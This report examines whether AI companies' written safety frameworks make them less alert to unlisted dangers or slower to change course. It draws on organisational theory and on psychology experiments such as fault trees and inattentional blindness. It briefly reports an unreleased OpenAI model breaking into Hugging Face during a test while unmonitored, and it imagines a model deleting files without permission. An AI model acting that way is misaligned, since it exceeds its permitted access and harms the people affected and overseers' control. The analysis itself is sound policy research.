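# Plan lock-in and the failure to update in AI companies' safety frameworks

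## What safety frameworks are and how they could fail to keep up

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company says how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Companies use different names for it (responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework, frontier safety framework), but the core is much the same. The company names a few dangers, describes the level of AI ability at which each would become serious, and promises particular protections for any model that reaches that level. OpenAI's first framework set a high bar for severity, covering risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or seriously harm many people.

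The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a policy that states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR thought wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it expected voluntary promises to be insufficient.

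### From a named danger to a safeguard

In their safety frameworks, companies make if-then commitments. If a model reaches a specified capability threshold, the company will have specified safeguards in place or delay the work until it does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, carried out one such commitment from start to finish in May 2025.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons next to those of other companies. A model crosses it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. To find out whether a model has that ability, a company runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or tends to do. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic measured how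 much the model helped novices, how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and how it scored on an open set of biology questions. The company judged that this model did not need stronger protection but that one of its next models might.

For the next model, Claude Opus 4, the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed, and required it to do so if it could not yet establish that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required the stronger protections, and released the model with them in place, keeping the option of removing them if further testing showed they were unnecessary. The protections were ready at release because, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) recounts, the company had begun work on them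 while its latest model still did not need them.

Some of the safeguards were classifiers, AI systems that monitor the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. More than 100 others protected the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model without any filters. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so that an attempt to copy such a large file should be noticeable before it finishes.

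Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever capability outran its safety procedures, and its *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023) described this promise as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

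### The three leading frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy first, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) designed it to address the risk of large-scale devastation, caused either by people misusing a model or by a model acting on its own against its designers' intent. The policy arranged safeguards in numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs; the Opus 4 protections were ASL-3. Anthropic spelled out the levels it would need soon but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank because, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0, it was hard to say what safeguards would suit models several generations away. This matters for any argument about rigidity because it means Anthropic knew it was writing part of the plan too early.

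OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which tracked four categories (cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy) and graded each from low to critical, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards, and would keep developing only those that scored high or lower. A preparedness team ran the tests and reported monthly, a Safety Advisory Group assessed the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decided, though the board could reverse the decision. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, tracks three categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). OpenAI now reports separately on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough.

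Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from 17 May 2024 and is now at version 3.1. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. To set them, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum ability a model would need to follow each one. Restricting the analysis to foreseeable paths is sensible, but a critic could object that it leaves out paths the company doesn't foresee.

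At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published one. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act now also call on developers of the most capable models to write these frameworks.

### Three ways of failing to keep up

A framework records what a company considered dangerous at the time of writing, and AI changes fast. When Anthropic wrote its first version, language models did little more than chat; by early 2026 they browsed the web, ran code and carried out multi-step tasks on their own. The charge against frameworks is that writing one makes a company less alert to dangers the framework doesn't list, or slower to abandon a plan when the evidence no longer supports it. This report calls that plan lock-in, meaning a loss of vigilance or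 flexibility caused by commitment to a plan. The causal claim is hard to establish because a company can miss a danger for many reasons unrelated to its framework.

One form of lock-in is neglecting risks that the framework doesn't list. A framework sets which tests staff run before a release, and a danger without a threshold may have no test, no deadline and nobody in charge of it. A safeguard can be narrow for good reason, since a filter for one danger is easier to build well than a filter for twenty. Anthropic, for example, stated openly that its ASL-3 deployment measures did not aim at problems unrelated to CBRN weapons. A narrow focus becomes neglect when people stop looking for other dangers because they have the list. OpenAI anticipated this in 2023, when it called its own list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and gave the preparedness team the standing task of looking for "unknown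 unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophe that nobody had yet thought to track.

Lock-in can also mean persisting with a plan that evidence has undermined. Suppose a test no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones, or the most likely attack turns out to use a route the safeguards don't cover. A locked-in company keeps running the test and reporting the result. In the worst case, it invests even more in the failing plan because it has already invested so much or because its managers are answerable for the original decision. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

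Redefinition under pressure is the opposite failure, in which a company changes course too easily and alters a threshold or duty because it has become burdensome to meet. Outsiders will find this very hard to distinguish from honest learning, since both produce a new version with a reasoned list of changes. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, after finishing its latest round three days late. In its running log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says the longer interval avoids rushed, lower-quality tests. That may well be right, but a company that found the old interval a nuisance would give the same reason.

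| Failure | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of unlisted risks | Outsiders, users or accidents bring unlisted dangers to light before the company's staff do; testing stays on the listed dangers; the list grows only after harm | Staff find unlisted dangers and act on them before anyone adds them to the framework |
| Persistence with an undermined plan | Long gaps between contrary evidence inside the company and a change of course; authors of the plan defend it longer than newcomers do | Quick changes, including embarrassing ones |
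| Redefinition under pressure | Changes come shortly before a model would trigger a costly duty, and mostly loosen it; the stated reasons concern cost or competitors | Changes tighten about as often as they loosen, and rest on new evidence about the danger |

Companies do revise these documents, some of them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, is the ninth version in under three years, and Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework. OpenAI has been slower, with two, and announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the second. These revisions count against simple lock-in, in which a company writes a plan and then fails to change it. They count much less against neglect, since a company can redraft its bioweapons threshold every quarter without considering other risks. They are also consistent with redefinition. The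 number of versions therefore shows little unless we also know the direction and timing of each change and what the company knew when it made it.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Every pattern in the table could also turn up at a company whose framework had no influence on it whatever.

Commercial competition is the obvious alternative explanation. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A company under that pressure has reason to skimp on unlisted dangers and loosen expensive duties, with or without a framework. The effects of competition and the framework can also combine. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports Anthropic's view that its old policy had created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model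 had crossed a high threshold, since crossing it would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. Competition gave the company a motive to avoid those consequences, but the framework tied them to the threshold, so it seems fair to attribute part of any such distortion to the framework.

A shortage of staff and time would produce much the same neglect. People busy with the required tests do not look for other dangers, and they may cut corners on the required tests as well. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. One way to distinguish a shortage from lock-in is to ask what a larger team would do. The extra people would investigate unlisted dangers if the problem was a shortage, but would only run more of the listed tests if it was lock-in.

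A company that can't yet measure risk well can look stubborn when it is only uncertain. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. OpenAI called its 2023 thresholds speculative. When measurements are this uncertain, even an open-minded company would react late, so evidence for lock-in has to come from cases in which the warning was clear at the time.

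Frameworks also change because companies learn. Both OpenAI and Anthropic describe their frameworks as living documents, and a first attempt at anything this new was bound to need changes. The trouble is that companies learn about the burdens of safety measures as well as about the dangers of AI. Anthropic points to a report in which the research institute RAND says that meeting its highest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible". A company that finds out no company can meet a standard alone has learned something real, even though the finding is also convenient for it.

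Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how one set of facts can support nearly all of these readings. During a test, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. That could reflect misplaced trust in a plan or poor measurement. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which would suggest a shortage of staff or a change of commercial priorities. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework after the breach looks like learning.

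### The opposite view and the missing comparison

The same events also count in the frameworks' favour, because a threshold set beforehand gave staff a point at which to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cites two developments that had underscored the growing risks: the break-in, and early evidence that a different model, Astra, might reach the framework's critical threshold for cyber ability. By then, OpenAI had paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

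The opposite hypothesis is that a written framework raises vigilance. On this view it acts as a forcing function, a rule that makes a company do safety work it would otherwise put off. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, though a company's account of its own policy deserves somewhat less weight than independent evidence. A framework also gives a company a reason to employ full-time model testers, who may notice dangers the framework doesn't list. If the hypothesis is right, safeguards should arrive sooner for listed dangers than for comparable unlisted ones, and evaluation teams should now and then be the first to report an unlisted danger. Both hypotheses can be true if a company looks harder at the dangers it has listed and less hard at everything else, in which case the question is which effect is larger.

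Nobody can observe how a company would have behaved over the same years without its safety framework, so the framework's effect can't be established conclusively. Comparing a company before and after it adopted one helps little, because the models, the market and the politics all changed in the same period. Comparing adopters with other companies is also unreliable, because the first to write a framework were presumably already worried about safety and would have behaved differently anyway. Almost all of the best-known American developers now have a framework, which leaves few to compare them with.

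Vigilance, meaning the effort people put into looking for danger and their readiness to act on what they find, is also hard to see from outside. Most of what the public knows about it comes from documents that the companies chose to publish. A year without incidents may mean that a company was alert, that it was lucky, or that nobody looked. The available evidence is indirect and comes from psychology experiments that give a plan to some people and not others, from older industries that have had decades to find out what their rules missed, and from the AI companies' framework revisions, close calls and staff departures.

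## Theories of how written plans affect attention

Most theories of how plans affect attention come from studies of oil companies, auditors and NASA, so applying them to AI companies' safety frameworks requires inference. Some theorists expect a plan to narrow what people notice, while others think people write plans largely for show, in which case a plan may have little effect on attention.

### Rules and expectations

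*Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) bases a theory of company behaviour on the fact that people can concentrate on only a few things at once. Managers act on the issues they focus on, and what they focus on depends mostly on their situation, such as a meeting with a certain agenda, and much less on their character. The company's rules, job roles and budgets determine which meetings take place, who attends and what they discuss. Focusing on an issue helps people see it and act on it, but makes them worse at seeing and acting on everything else.

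A safety framework changes these situations by putting the listed dangers on the agenda of the meeting where managers decide on a release. Any other danger comes up there only if somebody raises it unprompted. If the theory is right, staff at an AI company will miss some unlisted dangers that they would have taken seriously if anyone had asked about them. Ocasio thinks small differences in procedure can greatly change how a company adapts, so even a standing agenda item for unlisted risks might do a lot of good.

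The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome. Ocasio expects inertia at some companies, ill-judged change at others and successful adaptation at others, depending on whether procedures point managers towards the right issues. The theory is more useful for directing investigators to calendars, job descriptions and agendas. A later paper, *Attention to Attention* (2011), separates vigilance from selection, meaning what people end up attending to, so a company can be very vigilant and still attend to the wrong thing.

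Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* focuses more on small surprises. They think fighting fires is probably one of the best investments a company can make, even though managers complain that it keeps them from planning, because small problems that people ignore can grow into a crisis. A plan makes such problems easier to ignore because it sets out what should happen, and people then look for signs that events are going to plan and discount the rest. A detailed plan makes this worse. In *Sense and Reliability* (Harvard Business Review, 2003), Weick advises setting just enough guidelines to keep people moving, since a very specific plan looks more trustworthy than it is and people who have one tend to put off acting in a crisis.

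An AI company with a long, exact protocol for testing a model's knowledge of pathogens would then be slow to react to a strange result that fits none of its categories. Ocasio's theory, in which attention follows the agenda, implies that adding a danger to the framework corrects the neglect of that danger. But if detail itself breeds false confidence, a longer list makes people less alert to whatever is still missing from it. A vague framework is also risky, because managers who want to release a model can interpret a loose threshold to suit themselves.

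### Plans written for an audience

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke examines plans that nobody could have carried out, such as one for delivering the US mail after a nuclear war. Clarke calls them "fantasy documents", which managers and experts use to convince other people that a dangerous system is under control. The idea came from Clarke's research on the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. In the public library of Valdez, Alaska, Clarke discovered that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

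The planners need not be lying. Clarke explains in University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* that oil-industry planners took assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them almost unchanged to enormous spills. Government officials approved the resulting plans. Executives do not produce such plans alone. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, credits Clarke with showing that the plans come out of conflict among companies, regulators, courts, protest groups and the press.

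An AI company's safety framework would be a fantasy document if it promised, without testing, that filters that work on a chatbot would also work on a system that acts on its own for days. Clarke thinks society would be safer if organisations admitted what they cannot control. By that standard, it is reassuring that Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged gaps in their first frameworks.

Clarke wavers on whether fantasy documents make organisations less careful, as Guillén points out. In parts of the book, organisations carry on as they did before they had a plan. Applied to AI, that would mean frameworks cause no lock-in, because a company might well neglect unlisted dangers but would have neglected them without a framework too. Towards the end, Clarke argues that people who believe in their plan become less vigilant and may put less into prevention. Guillén suspects that this later view is correct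 but wanted better support for it. Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* offers a little support, describing how the company running the Alaskan pipeline grew so confident that it gave its dedicated spill team other main duties. But years without a catastrophe could have produced the same confidence without a plan.

Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, describes people who keep records for whoever may later assign blame. An auditor's primary risk is that a client's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. As managers divide a process into finer documented steps, employees worry more about visibly failing to comply, and Power thinks this leaves them "increasingly distracted from first order risk issues". For example, academics protect themselves by writing blander references, and employers who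 can no longer learn much from them hire consultants to check applicants instead.

At an AI company, staff would be blamed mainly for failures involving listed dangers, because skipping a promised evaluation is an obvious breach, while missing a danger that nobody had thought to list looks like bad luck. Staff who want to avoid blame would therefore probably prefer tests that leave a tidy record to open-ended probing, and write longer risk reports that are no more informative. None of this requires bad faith, and Power regards it as completely rational for each person. Power (2009), in *The risk management of nothing*, goes further and describes the security that company-wide risk systems provide as "at best limited to certain states of the world", which is close to the criticism that a safety framework protects a company only against the dangers it lists.

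Power (2004) argues from examples and does not measure how much attention people lose. Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, takes a milder view, accepting that auditing does not inherently destroy value and may add to it. Written records also let outsiders see when a company has fallen short. Anthropic could admit to finishing a round of evaluations three days late only because it had committed to a deadline.

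### Living with warnings

People can also look for a danger, find a warning and carry on. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 to an honest mistake that built up over years. Engineers found a fault in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and applied a fix. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to view the fault as an acceptable risk, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a safety standard become normal inside an organisation. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, adds that knowledge stayed in separate parts of NASA and that staff minimised or explained away unwelcome test results.

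Suppose that testers at an AI company find a model occasionally deleting files without permission, which they had expected never to see. They identify a cause, retrain the model and release it, and nothing terrible happens. When they test the next model, they treat a low rate of deletions as the baseline and check only whether it has risen. Every decision follows procedure. If Vaughan's theory applies, the tolerated level will rise gradually from release to release, without any single decision to accept the final level. A written threshold could counteract this by reminding testers of the original standard, but only if it covers the behaviour in question and the company doesn't change it.

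Unlike normalisation, escalation of commitment requires a personal stake in the plan, according to the account that the organisational psychologist Barry Staw gave and tested in a 1976 experiment. When someone is responsible for a choice that turns out badly, giving up would mean admitting to themselves and their colleagues that they were wrong, while putting in more money or effort preserves the hope of being proved right. They therefore invest more after a failure, whereas someone with no stake would cut the losses. *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (Weick, 1988) makes the related point that people's commitments and expectations affect how they make sense of a crisis, so a committed manager may sincerely read bad news as good.

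This predicts that employees who wrote an AI company's safety framework will defend a failing test longer than colleagues who arrived later, and that the company will often not change course until its staff changes. The more publicly a manager has tied their reputation to a commitment, the harder it should be for them to drop it. But the framework's writers may instead defend a test because they understand it better than newcomers do. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing whether the writers' confidence rises or falls when the test gives a wrong answer.

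### Why a written rule could make people more alert

Sometimes a company needs to stick to its plan. Months before a release, managers can readily agree that a powerful model should wait for better safeguards. In the week before release, a rival may have just launched, investors may be impatient, and managers may feel unable to wait. If they made a public promise earlier, and breaking it would hurt them, the promise helps them resist that pressure. This precommitment argument explains how a framework could act as a forcing function.

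A penalty for breaking a promise can protect safety work from deadline pressure, but too large a penalty can keep the work going after it stops being worthwhile. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a piece of safety work costs 6 and brings a benefit of 10. Managers under deadline pressure count only half the benefit, so they skip the work unless breaking their promise carries a penalty above 1, in lost trust or departing staff. Now suppose new evidence shows that the true benefit is only 5, so the work is no longer worth its cost. Managers under pressure value it at 2.5 and rightly drop it, unless the penalty is above 3.5. A penalty between 1 and 3.5 therefore gives the right result in both cases, while a lower one allows redefinition under pressure and a higher one produces plan lock-in. A company can make the right penalty easier to set by agreeing beforehand that new evidence about the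 danger is a good reason to change a commitment and a rival's launch is not.

If the argument is right, expensive safeguards and delayed releases should be most common where companies have made written commitments to them, and a company that has made such commitments should resist pressure from a competitor longer than one that hasn't. The argument gives much less reason to expect extra effort on dangers that the commitments don't list.

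A list could help people find problems it leaves out, by making the listed work easier. Ocasio draws on experiments by the psychologists Shiffrin and Schneider, who distinguished controlled from automatic processing. A new driver has to think about every gear change, but with practice this becomes automatic and leaves attention for other things. Organisations can achieve something similar. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and organizations*, describe a long tradition of research that treats organisations as a response to the limits of human attention, in which hierarchy and task design direct people to what matters. At an AI company, the first round of cyber tests may take up a team's whole week. By the tenth, software may run most of the tests, leaving the team time to probe the model in ways nobody planned. Without a list, the team would have to decide from scratch what to check before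 every release.

Whether this happens depends on managers, who may fill the free hours with more listed tests. Another drawback of routine, which Ocasio mentions, is that automatic processing is difficult to alter. A team could become very efficient at running an obsolete test.

Attention to one rule may also spread to related conduct. Ocasio cites field experiments by Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren on littering in parks and parking garages, in which the effect of signs about public behaviour depended on how strongly people associated the message with not littering. If safety staff react in the same way, a threshold for cyberattacks should make them more alert to online fraud but little more alert to a less related danger, such as users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. This is only a hint, because littering is very different from AI testing, but the size of any such spillover matters a great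 deal.

### An illustration with invented hours

Whether a framework's gain on listed hazards outweighs its cost on the others depends partly on how many hazards are on the list. The following example is an illustration, and all its figures are made up. Suppose that a team which spends h hours searching a group of hazards has this chance of catching any particular one:

1 − exp(−h/20)

The first hours are the most productive. Twenty hours give a 63% chance, and another twenty raise it only to 86%.

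Without a framework, the team spends 40 hours on the hazards that a framework would list, which is enough to catch 86% of them, and 20 hours on all other hazards, which is enough to catch 63%. With a framework, managers find more time for safety, but nearly all of it goes to the listed hazards. The team now spends 95 hours on those and catches 99% of them, but it spends only 5 hours on the rest and catches 22%.

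Let p be the share of serious hazards that are on the list. The team catches 0.865p + 0.632(1 − p) of all serious hazards without the framework and 0.991p + 0.221(1 − p) with it. The framework raises the catch rate by about 13 percentage points for listed hazards and lowers it by about 41 for unlisted ones. It helps overall only if 0.127p > 0.411(1 − p), or when p is above about 76%. The framework raises the overall catch rate from 84% to 91% if the list covers 90% of serious hazards, but lowers it from 75% to 61% if the list covers half. No company can know its own p, because that would mean counting hazards nobody has thought of.

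The 76% is very sensitive to the assumptions, as one can see by changing them one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Share of serious hazards that must be on the list |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| With the framework, the team spends 10 hours on unlisted hazards instead of 5 | 65% |
| Listed hazards do twice as much harm as unlisted ones | 62% |
| Hazards take three times as long to find (h/60 in place of h/20) | 40% |
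| Without the framework, deadline pressure cuts the search to 20 and 10 hours | 32% |
| Five hours on listed hazards do as much to catch unlisted ones as one hour of direct search | 30% |

The framework looks bad mainly because of two of the original assumptions. One is that the team was already so good at finding listed hazards that 55 more hours hardly help, and the other is that work on the list uncovers no unlisted hazards. Another assumption is that a team without a framework still gets its 60 hours, but under the precommitment argument it may not.

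The example also assumes that managers assign 95 of the 100 hours to the list. If they assigned 60 hours to the list and 40 to other hazards, the team would catch 95% of listed hazards and 86% of the others. It would then catch a larger share of both than the team without a framework, however short the list.

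## Laboratory experiments on planning, attention and commitment

The example with invented hours assumed that people put less effort into whatever a list leaves out. Psychologists have tested that idea, and the idea that people stick with failing plans, on students, car mechanics and radiologists. They can control what each participant sees and compare the results, which nobody can do with AI companies. But most of their tasks are short, and none involves a safety framework.

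### Lists with missing branches

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw a version without three of the named branches. Each student estimated how many of 100 failed starts belonged to each branch shown.

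A student who noticed that the short tree was missing branches should have given "other" everything those branches would have received. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how far people fell short. The last column below shows people's actual increase as a share of the necessary increase.

| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the short tree | What it should have been | Part of the increase made |
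|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches that students could still see. When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were absent, for instance, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. This happened even though all the students had been told in the instructions that the categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. OpenAI gave readers a similar warning in 2023, when it said its list of dangers was incomplete.

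The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made 41% of the necessary increase and students made 16% with the same tree. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the short one, so the difference is uncertain.

In a second study, people who saw a short tree also gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail to start. This result is the more worrying one for AI companies, because staff who work from an incomplete list may underestimate the total danger from a model as well as the dangers the list omits.

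Psychologists have argued about the cause ever since. *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (Hirt and Castellan, 1988) suggested that people stretch the remaining categories to cover the missing causes. Someone who sees no branch for the ignition system may count an electrical fault under "battery" rather than forget it. *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested this explanation against two others, that missing causes don't come to mind and that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, and looked separately at which causes people thought of and how they sorted them. They found that failure to think of the missing causes was a broad problem and that unclear categories made it worse, while trust in the tree explained none of the error.

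In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen proposed another cause, that people start by giving every listed category an equal probability and then adjust too little. Their five studies support this, and they argue that the older explanations can't fully account for the results.

The even split doesn't fully account for the 1978 results either. If people divided the chances evenly and never adjusted, "other" and the three branches missing from the short tree would together receive four sevenths, or 57%, on the full tree. On the short tree, "other" would receive a quarter. The difference, 32 percentage points, is the largest error an even split can produce. The students' errors were larger, at 33 and 38 points, even though they clearly did adjust, since they gave the battery five times the chance they gave mischief. The mechanics' error was 23 points,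 so an even split could explain theirs.

Fox and Clemen found that people who knew more about the subject showed a smaller bias, but even top experts in decision analysis still showed it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes the same pattern with fault trees, where better-informed people were more accurate but did not adjust completely.

*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication with a plan that reviewers had assessed in advance, supports the even-split effect but describes it as "more nuanced and context-dependent than expected". In the original experiments, people tended to give a higher probability when asked whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week than when asked whether the hottest day would be Sunday. The two questions are equivalent, but the first brings to mind two possibilities and the second seven.

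The cause matters for AI companies. If unlisted dangers don't come to mind, nobody looks for them. If people interpret the listed categories broadly, testers may well notice a new danger but record it as a variety of an old one. That does less harm, unless the safeguards for the old danger don't work on the new one. If people start from an even split among the categories, a company that lists three dangers and "other" may give "other" about a quarter of its attention, whatever the real risk.

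### Searching for one thing

People can also miss something in plain view. For *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed 192 people a film, just over a minute long, of two teams passing basketballs. Each viewer counted one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked across the scene for about five seconds, and 46% of viewers did not notice. Of those who kept separate counts of bounced and thrown passes, 55% missed the event, compared with 36% of those who kept a single count.

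The gorilla suit was black, and 58% of viewers watching the black team saw it, compared with 27% of those watching the white team. People are apparently more likely to notice things that resemble what they are looking for. This agrees with the littering experiments and suggests that any extra alertness from a framework would spread mainly to dangers that resemble the ones it lists.

Many laboratories have reproduced the basic finding. But *Sensitivity to Visual Features in Inattentional Blindness* (Nartker and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments with about 25,000 participants, found that people who said they had seen nothing unusual could still guess better than chance where an unexpected object had been or what colour it was. So a manager may learn more by asking testers about particular features of a model's behaviour than by asking whether anything odd happened.

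Experts also miss things they are not looking for. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of the 25 untrained people who did the same task noticed it.

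Radiologists can also overlook abnormalities that, unlike a picture of a gorilla, could endanger a patient. In *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (2021), Lauren Williams and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to check scans for lung cancer, and the final scan contained a breast mass 9 cm across. When the radiologists were concentrating on lung nodules, 66% of them missed the mass. In a follow-up study, 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed it. Neither experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would miss the mass.

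Of all these experiments, this one most closely resembles the neglect of unlisted risks. The participants were professionals, and they missed something serious within their own field. The 66% and 3% figures come from separate studies, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap, but it's hard to believe they account for most of it.

This result also suggests that the harm comes from giving people a narrow task, whether or not it is written down. The radiologists who found the mass had instructions too, but broader ones. A written framework that tells staff to look for anything dangerous, as part of OpenAI's first one did, would be more like those broader instructions.

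### What specific plans help and hinder

Most research on planning finds that it helps. Psychologists have studied personal if-then plans, such as "if it is seven o'clock on Monday, then I will go for a run", since the 1990s. In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which means that a typical person with a plan does better than about 74% of people who have the same goal and no plan. In *The When and How of Planning*, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) combined 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome.

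Results outside the laboratory can be weaker. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, Carrera and colleagues (2018) had gym members plan the days and times of their visits, but this made essentially no difference to how often they went.

If-then plans have the same form as an AI company's if-then commitments, and they work partly by removing a decision. A person who has already decided to run at seven o'clock doesn't have to weigh it up again when the alarm rings. This supports the view of a framework as a forcing function, at least for the dangers it lists. But a runner who makes such a plan wants to run, and the research is much less help for managers who would rather release a model than wait for safeguards.

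Planning may also help less when people have several goals. Medical Xpress' *When does planning interfere with achieving our goals?* (2012) describes work by Amy Dalton and Stephen Spiller, who noted that most research had looked at plans for a single goal, although most people have several. They found that specific plans helped people with one goal but not people with many, who became discouraged when planning made them see how much they had taken on. A framework that sets tests and safeguards for four dangers at once is closer to the case of many goals, though a company, unlike a consumer, can hire more people.

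The main evidence that specific plans can do harm comes from a 2012 paper by E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister. *Committed but Closed-Minded* found that people with a specific plan were more likely to pass up an unplanned opportunity to reach the same goal. This resembles persisting with an undermined plan, on a small scale, because the goal stayed the same and a better route had opened up. However, this is one paper, while hundreds of tests have examined the benefits of specific plans.

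*Consider it done!* (2011), an earlier paper by the same pair, suggests how this might happen. The researchers reminded people of unmet goals, which then intruded on their thoughts while they read something unrelated and made them worse at solving anagrams. When people were allowed to make specific plans for those goals, the interference disappeared, although nobody had yet carried out a plan. An AI company would be showing the same effect if its staff stopped worrying about bioweapons once the framework had a section on them, possibly long before the safeguards were finished.

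The same result could count in favour of frameworks. The anagram solvers did better at the unrelated task once they had a plan, so a plan may leave staff more attention for dangers it doesn't list. Practice at routine tests may have the same effect.

This mechanism warrants caution because it draws on the Zeigarnik effect, the old claim that unfinished tasks stay in the mind, and a recent meta-analysis weakens that claim. *Interruption, Recall and Resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) combined decades of experiments and found no general memory advantage for unfinished tasks, although people did tend to return to them. The meta-analysis doesn't refute Masicampo and Baumeister's results, because they measured intrusive thoughts rather than memory for tasks.

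Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) looked at attention more directly in *Mindsets and Pre-conscious Open-mindedness to Incidental Information*. Participants who were still weighing a personal decision took in more of the irrelevant words shown during a separate task than those who had moved on to planning how to carry one out. If this holds for companies, the best time to ask staff about unlisted dangers is before the company settles the framework's text.

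### Staying with a losing choice

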